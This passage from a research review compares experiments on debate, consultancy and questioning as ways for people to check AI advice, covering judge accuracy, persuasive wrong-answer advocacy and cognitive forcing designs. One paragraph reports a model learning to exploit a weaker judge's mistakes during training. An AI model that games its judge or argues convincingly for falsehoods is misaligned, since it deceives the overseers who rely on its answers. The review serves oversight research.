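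| He and colleagues | Loan decisions with a dashboard or chatbot | No explanation, dashboard, three chatbots | 306 | All explanations increased overreliance; the GPT-4 chatbot was worse than the dashboard | Partly, it randomized the form of interaction |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Help with charts while learning to predict bicycle rentals | Chatbot or fixed written guidance | 42, preliminary | No significant difference | Yes |
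| Chang and colleagues | Compulsory chat about exam questions | People alone, people with a chatbot, chatbot alone | 650 in the main study | In mathematics, people with GPT-4o beat people alone but not GPT-4o alone | No, it randomized chat against no AI |
| Yazan and colleagues | Optional chat and web search after a static answer | Warm or neutral chatbot, right or wrong answer | 199 | People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong | No, it observed who asked |

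## Experiments in which two systems argue opposite sides

In most of those experiments, people had to think of their own questions. A second adviser that argues for a different answer could raise points they miss. In the bathroom example, a reader could check all five calculations and still miss the alcove. But if a second AI system argues that the area is 52 square feet rather than 50, it has to give a reason. The obvious one is the alcove, which the reader can then find on the floor plan.

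Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They argued that training systems to win debates would make them more truthful, provided that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The judge doesn't need to know where an error is, because the opposing system has a reason to point it out. But that system has the same reason to attack a correct answer, so the judge still has to work out which system to believe.

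### How debate and consultancy work

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using short-story questions from QuALITY, the set that Bowman's participants answered. The advisers could read the whole story, but the judge couldn't. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one.

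A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. Two debaters, one for each answer, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge could comment or ask questions, and the debaters replied in turn.
4. After each round, the judge either asked for another or stopped and gave final probabilities.

Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted any quotation that matched the story word for word, so the judge knew those words were in the story. The two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

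In the consultancy setup, a single adviser had twice the space of a debater and argued for the wrong answer half the time, without the judge knowing when. This is a harsher test than ordinary chatbot use, because a chatbot is usually right and isn't normally told to defend a wrong answer.

Each judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who assigned 90% to the right answer after two extra rounds would score −0.25. A judge who stopped at once would score −1 with 50% on each answer, and −4.3 with 95% on the wrong answer.

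### Human and AI advisers

The advisers were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, or GPT-4. The judges were always people.

| Advisers | Judges right in debates | Judges right in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

With human advisers, debate was significantly better (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds on average (2.7 compared with 4.0). With GPT-4, there was no significant difference. Human debate was also the only arrangement in which the average judge scored better than −1. In the other three, judges would have done better on average by saying 50% and stopping, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

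The comparison wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues added consultancy and then AI advisers partway through the study, and the people who took part changed over time. All 19 participants worked for the university, and six were on the research team.

Judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers that human consultants argued for. With GPT-4 as the consultant, they rejected 87% of the wrong answers but also 26% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges could often catch it making an obviously false claim or get it to argue for the other side. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges found no such claim but couldn't be sure there wasn't one.

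Questioning a single AI system therefore worked well here partly because the system was a poor advocate. Newer models argue much better. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than elite human debaters. The results with human consultants may be the better guide to how well questioning works when a current model defends a wrong answer.

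### Judges who could ask and judges who could only read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories but only AI advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Every debate and consultancy had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument for debaters and 300 for consultants. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

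In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only a question and its two answers got 60% right.

Khan and colleagues also varied whether the judge could ask questions:

| Arrangement | Who questioned the advisers | Who chose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
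| Interactive debate | The same person | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The same person | A person |

Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. By a rough calculation, there were about 240 judgments of each kind of debate, so questioning could still have raised or lowered accuracy by up to 6 percentage points. Judges also had only two chances to ask questions, and an opponent was already challenging each adviser.

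The two kinds of consultancy didn't differ significantly either, but both included questions. Judges in static consultancies read a conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant, so the experiment compared a person's questions with a model's rather than with none. Although being able to ask added little to a debate, the experiment doesn't show whether it would help someone using a single AI system.

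Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges. In debates, these judges were less accurate when a model could question the advisers. The researchers also tried up to six rounds, but extra rounds didn't help in debates. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got markedly worse after the second round.

Extra rounds did help in consultancies. Both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive as the questioning went on, so the judge caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. Accuracy rose because the additional errors caught outnumbered the additional right answers rejected. If the consultant were right more than half the time, the same increase in suspicion would help less and could lower accuracy.

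### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments, which came from 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates. Michael and colleagues did the same for the errors with human advisers. Each error could have several causes.

| Cause, as a share of errors | Khan, consultancies | Khan, debates | Michael, consultancies | Michael, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
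| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant who was wrong | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Adviser with the right answer used evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Debater with the right answer didn't respond to the opponent | – | 26% | 0% | 21% |

Michael's percentages come from only about 25 errors in each column, but both studies show the same main problem with consultancy. A consultant could choose quotations that made the wrong answer plausible and avoid those that disproved it. Judges tried to get the missing evidence by asking for it, but often failed. If none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

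In a debate, the opponent can find and quote a passage the other side left out, so the reader doesn't have to look for it, but the opponent may do this badly. Most errors in Khan's debates involved a debater who had the right answer but chose poor quotations, sometimes repeating old ones when a decisive passage was available.

Judges can also miss evidence that is in front of them. The theory of interactive proofs usually assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for two kinds of failure in each round: the check can pass a false claim, or the person can carry it out wrongly. Its guarantees depend on limits on both kinds of failure, which someone would have to estimate for each use. The oversights in the table suggest that the second kind is common.

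Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were also more accurate on debates between GPT-4 models than on debates between weaker models.

This matters because training on human approval can teach a model to defend wrong answers more convincingly, as Wen and colleagues found. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. When the model trained alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against its answers, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. But without limits on both debaters, the critic could learn to exploit the judge. No people judged these debates,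 so we don't know whether a critic trained this way would help or mislead a human reader.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Readers of an unfamiliar story start with no opinion about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people had argued about for years. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

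GPT-4o played the advisers and had reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a second adviser but not of asking questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The average for consultancy conceals two large changes in opposite directions, which can be calculated from the paper's detailed results:

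| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, adviser right (218 sessions) | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultancy, adviser wrong (230 sessions) | 60.9% | 37.4% |

People moved strongly towards the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Before the conversation, 61% disagreed with the answer the consultant would defend when it was wrong, and 38% when it was right. Afterwards, 37% and 16% disagreed. Questioning the consultant hardly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.6 to 0.7).

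These figures suggest that people would get more right answers from a single consultant than from a debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. This assumes that they would respond to a more accurate consultant in the same way, so they would still accept most of its errors.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views and raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15 points in the mainstream group. Among sceptics, it was under 5 points and not significant (p = 0.2), although a caption in the paper gives a much smaller p-value. The two advantages didn't differ significantly (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

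After consultancy, people also misjudged how confident to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

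### A newer model without checked quotations

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser, a much more capable model than those in the earlier studies. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion and black holes. The judges had no special knowledge of them and couldn't look anything up. The advisers had no text hidden from the judges, and no software checked their quotations.

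Ninety-two people read a finished debate without being able to ask questions, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people chatted with a single consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. In the debate group, 19 people changed from a wrong answer to a right one and four changed the other way. In the consultant group, 16 people changed to a right answer and 18 to a wrong one.

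People became more accurate when they read two advisers, but not when they questioned one. However, the groups differed in both the number of advisers and whether people could ask questions, and the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve. By a rough calculation, the difference in final accuracy could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The difference in improvement is clearer, at between 2 and 36 points in favour of debate.

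Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 percentage points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, so about four in ten still chose the wrong answer after reading the debate. This overall gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the first group's 16 points.

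### How much depends on verified quotations

In one of the debates Carro and colleagues reproduce, the first debater says that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976. The second denies that anyone had achieved reliable supersonic passenger flight. Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this, but other readers have only two confident accounts to choose between.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which advisers can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise an adviser could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true. In both debate and consultancy, model judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments than when they also saw the quotations. They were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, so the arguments evidently helped the adviser who was wrong.

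They didn't repeat this test with people, but 16 of their human judges answered a survey, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In Khan's debates, people gained about 28 points over guessing from the question alone, compared with 7 in Rahman's and 10 in Carro's. The tasks and judges differed too much to show that verification caused the larger gain, but the result fits the idea that debates work best when the judge has something to check.

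Even a verified quotation can mislead, as the highlighted praise does in Fok's invented film review. A debate judge has some protection against this because the opponent can quote the text that follows it.

For debate to help, an opponent also has to know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues review experiments with model judges and report that, when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

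### Seeing both sides or hearing an exchange

Debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets the advisers respond to each other. The benefit might come entirely from seeing both cases. Arguments for both sides, without rebuttals, showed some promise in Palod's study, and reading both sides before a chat helped Recchia's participants when the model was wrong.

Khan's results with model judges support this explanation. The debaters wrote their first arguments at the same time, so a one-round debate is just two one-sided explanations side by side. The model judges did best after one or two rounds. If rebuttals were what exposed errors, accuracy should have kept rising at least until each side had answered the other.

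Experiments with people give some reason to doubt that debate helps. Carro and colleagues describe two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in which debates of one and two turns didn't help people answer QuALITY questions, so seeing a short case for each side isn't always enough. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could refute the other. But they don't report how often judges stopped that early and chose the right answer, so stopping early may not have caused the errors.

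Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to read either the opening statements alone or a full debate of the same length. None of the four experiments with human judges made this comparison.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent has to find a flaw before it can expose it. Suppose one system gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. If its opponent can't check the intermediate results either, the opponent can only claim that there must be a mistake somewhere.

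Someone arguing against a correct 1,000-step proof could say the same thing. A judge therefore can't always believe the accusation without rejecting correct proofs, or always dismiss it without accepting false ones. Researchers call such cases obfuscated arguments. They undermine the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and they can arise even when the system that made the argument didn't hide the flaw on purpose.

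According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have worked out conditions under which some forms of debate remain reliable even with obfuscated arguments. Their work is mathematical, and the experiments with people didn't test such arguments. Khan's debates were at most 900 words, Michael's sessions averaged about 1,000, and a few lines from a story could often decide the question.

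Some questions were hard to settle by debate. In 26% of the errors in Khan's debates, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that some debates may end in a stalemate because both arguments are too complex for the judge. They hope that judges would then say they were unsure, but their own judges were overconfident when they gave an answer more than a 90% probability.

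## Questions the system puts to the reader

In a debate, an opponent points out the flaw and the judge only has to recognise it. A single AI system can instead ask the reader questions, and their effect depends on what it asks. For the bathroom floor with the alcove, the system could ask before answering whether the reader wants the area in square feet or square metres. That is the reader's choice, so no reply is wrong, and they can answer without looking at the floor plan. If the system instead asks whether the plan shows any tiles outside the main rectangle, the reader has to look at the plan and will probably find the alcove.

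The question about units is a clarifying question, and the question about tiles is a probing one. In experiments, people who answered clarifying questions checked the system's answer less, but some kinds of probing questions helped people find flaws.

### Asking about preferences before recommending

AI assistants increasingly ask users what they want before recommending a product or planning a trip. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect the way people treat the recommendation. They randomly assigned 180 people to answer two clarifying questions first or to get the recommendation immediately.

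Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it oneself or pay someone else to. The recommendation was about 200 words long, with a paragraph on each part.

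One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each violated one. In the smart lock example, the faulty paragraph recommended installing the lock yourself but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the chat, so people could catch the violation by comparing two short texts.

Zheng and colleagues chose to test broken requirements after a pilot with 21 people. Each person saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and one with a factual error that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The main experiment therefore tested errors that are relatively easy to catch, and people would probably miss factual errors more often.

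The researchers prepared all the paragraphs in advance. If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph on that part followed the participant's choice, even if that choice broke the requirement. Otherwise, the paragraph followed one of the two options at random. Participants then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request. The researchers instructed them to compare each recommendation with the requirements but never mentioned errors.

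| Measure | No questions | After two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the recommendation (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| Planted violations named in a request | 38% | 30% |

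Every difference in the table is significant except the last (p = 0.14). People who answered questions felt the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and saw less need to double-check its recommendations (5.1 against 5.7). The two groups' ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

### More acceptance, about the same discrimination

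The questions made people more willing to accept recommendations but hardly changed their ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones. Without questions, people rejected 61% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of about 0.56. After questions, they rejected 48% of the wrong ones and 24% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.66. Their threshold for rejecting a recommendation rose by almost 0.4 standard deviations.

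This shift could be useful when an assistant is usually right. If 90 of 100 recommendations were correct and people responded as they did here, those who had answered questions would accept about 14 more correct recommendations and one more wrong one.

Both values of d′ are rough estimates. If we treat all 540 judgments as independent, the change in d′ could be anywhere from a drop of about 0.4 to a gain of about 0.6. The rates also pool everyone's judgments, and we can't calculate a useful d′ for any individual because each person saw only one correct recommendation.

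People also rejected some correct recommendations because of taste. Someone who wanted a quiet hotel might reject a lively one that met every requirement. This was more common without questions, because the assistant then picked every option at random. Based on the paper's totals, people asked for a different option because of taste after about 21% of correct recommendations without questions and 11% with them. Taste could account for about two-thirds of the 15-point difference in how often people rejected correct recommendations. It also makes the group without questions look worse at telling right from wrong than it was, so people may have been somewhat worse at this after questions, even though the d′ values were similar.

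Counting only the violations people named avoids this problem, because people almost never claimed a violation that wasn't there (about 1% of cases in both groups). On this measure, the group that had answered questions did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Errors next to a clarified point

The assistant asked about only two of the three parts of each decision, so Zheng and colleagues could also compare violations in those two parts with violations in the third.

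| Recommendations with a violation | No questions | Questions asked, violation elsewhere | Questions asked, violation in a clarified part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recommendation accepted | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph accepted | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Violation named | 38% | 37% | 23% |

All the differences between the last two columns are significant. People who answered questions did almost as well as those who answered none when the violation was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They did so in much less time, so the shorter review doesn't seem to explain the missed errors. The drop in detection was mostly in the parts people had just discussed.

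After the experiment, the researchers explained each violation and asked people whether they had noticed it. People accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the 162 cases where they said they had noticed that specific problem. They accepted it in 90% of the 84 cases where they said they had only suspected something was wrong, close to the 92% among people who had noticed nothing. People may remember suspicions they didn't have at the time, but the figures suggest that a vague doubt doesn't help readers reject a faulty paragraph unless it leads them to the faulty part.

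### Why answering a question can discourage checking

Zheng and colleagues offer one explanation from grounding theory. When someone tells the assistant that they want to fit the lock themselves and the recommendation describes how, they have good evidence that the assistant understood the request. They may then treat the whole subject of installation as settled, including the deadline, which nobody discussed.

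Another possibility is that people scrutinise a paragraph less when it fits their wishes, whether or not they answered a question. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of answering, because the paragraphs that came after a question also matched the person's choice. Researchers could separate them by personalising some recommendations from a stored profile, without asking anything. People may also have read faster because the questions had introduced them to the options, though that doesn't easily explain why they felt less need to double-check.

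In the experiment, the faulty paragraphs followed the person's choice as closely as the correct ones did, so following it was no evidence that the recommendation met the requirement. Everyday assistants may be different. If an assistant that keeps track of preferences is also better at keeping track of deadlines, the reader can reasonably be somewhat more confident in its recommendation. But they would still have to compare the delivery date with the deadline to know whether that particular recommendation was right.

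### Asking whether a claim holds

A probing question can direct the reader to that comparison. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an explanation from an AI system, and others got the relevant information from the system as a question.

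Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one of the items. The statement was that governments can't create equality of opportunity, and its only support was that a 2010 British equality bill was repealed. The system asked whether the failure of one bill meant that no other government action could succeed. The question points readers to the weak step, but they still have to decide whether the conclusion follows.

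In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people recognised significantly more of the flawed statements when the system asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. They also wanted more information before making up their minds, whereas Zheng's participants felt less need to double-check after clarifying questions.

Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one item, the claim that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half the participants found the statement logical, but 70% spotted the unjustified generalisation when the system put the idea as a question. These figures are second-hand and cover only one item, so they are a poor guide to the overall size of the effect.

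The system in this experiment was always right about the logic, so its questions could point to a real flaw. An AI system that wrongly treats a Go board as having 100 squares has no reason to ask about the board's size. It might ask about the doubling instead, which the reader would find to be correct. The wording of the experiment's questions also hints at the answer. When a system asks whether one failed bill proves that all government action must fail, most people can tell that the expected answer is "no". Similarly worded questions might lead people to reject sound arguments too.

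Explanations that aren't questions can also improve judgment. In the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ordinary explanations by a language model were the only kind of help with which people beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. People also recovered from more of the model's errors with these explanations than with experts' explanations. The two experiments used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

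Probing questions can also lead people to change a right answer or become more confident in a wrong one. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes people who specified the forces on a metal bracket for a design program while an AI agent asked them questions. The agent's early questions helped one person correct a mistake. When it later asked what would happen if the forces were set up incorrectly, the same person doubted a correct setting and changed it for the worse. Another person had fixed a surface in place and applied a force to it, which cancelled the force's effect. When the agent asked why, the person explained the choice and became more convinced that it was right. These are only two individual cases.

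### Making people commit to an answer first

A system can also ask people for their own answer before it shows its suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three "cognitive forcing functions". The term comes from medicine, where it refers to measures such as checklists that interrupt quick judgments and make people think. In the other two designs, people either waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it.

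The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their flavour and carbohydrate content. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. The table shows how well participants did at picking the ingredient to remove.

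| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices. But people using them still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, who got 49% right. Across all meals, the forcing designs were not significantly better than showing the suggestion at once.

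When the AI was right, people with the forcing designs chose the right ingredient in about 67% of meals, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, based on the averages in the table. That would explain why they caught more errors but got no more right overall. If every departure from the AI's choice counts as a rejection, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with the forcing designs. These are rough estimates from rounded and statistically adjusted averages, but they suggest that the forcing designs helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones a little better, as well as making them more sceptical.

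The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a half-minute wait. Everyone in He's loan experiment committed to an answer first, and those who got explanations still gave up many correct answers.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people were less satisfied with the forcing designs. People found them significantly more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences weren't significant. Comparing individual ratings gives clearer evidence, since people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chose between designs by customer ratings could therefore end up with the one that lets more errors through.

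The benefits may also be greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient to remove and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a non-significant rise from 3% to 6% among people who enjoy it less. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove, so the difference depends on the measure.

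### Recent tests with language models

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI-assisted writing in a controlled experiment with 214 people, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In one task, people had to analyse a long set of product reviews. The AI system produced a draft and a plan of the steps it had taken to write it. The system asked people short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

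One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A control group got no questions. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, but people thought the what-if questions helped them more. Asking both kinds didn't appear to add anything and may have been worse than asking only about assumptions.

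This is closer to a test of probing questions than Buçinca's experiment was. The earlier designs only gave people time or a reason to think of their own answer. None of them asked people why the AI might be wrong, though Ghosh and colleagues describe them as making people consider that. A question about assumptions gives readers something specific to look for. It may work even when the system can't identify its own mistake, because the reader searches the whole plan for unstated premises. Someone checking the bathroom calculation this way might notice that it assumes the floor is a rectangle.

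Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to force people to think didn't reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, and they helped especially little with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites evidence that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw none of it, but that showing the complete solution worked even better. Withholding information to make people think can also deprive them of what they need to check the answer.

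None of these experiments compared clarifying and probing questions on the same answers, so the contrast between them comes from different tasks and different errors. The timing also differed. Zheng's assistant asked its questions before it gave a recommendation, and Danry's system asked about a statement that people could already see. Zheng and colleagues suggest following a recommendation with a question that asks users to compare it with their requirements. For the smart lock, the assistant could ask which part will arrive last and whether that leaves time to install the lock within the week. They haven't tested whether such a question would undo the effect of the earlier clarifying questions.
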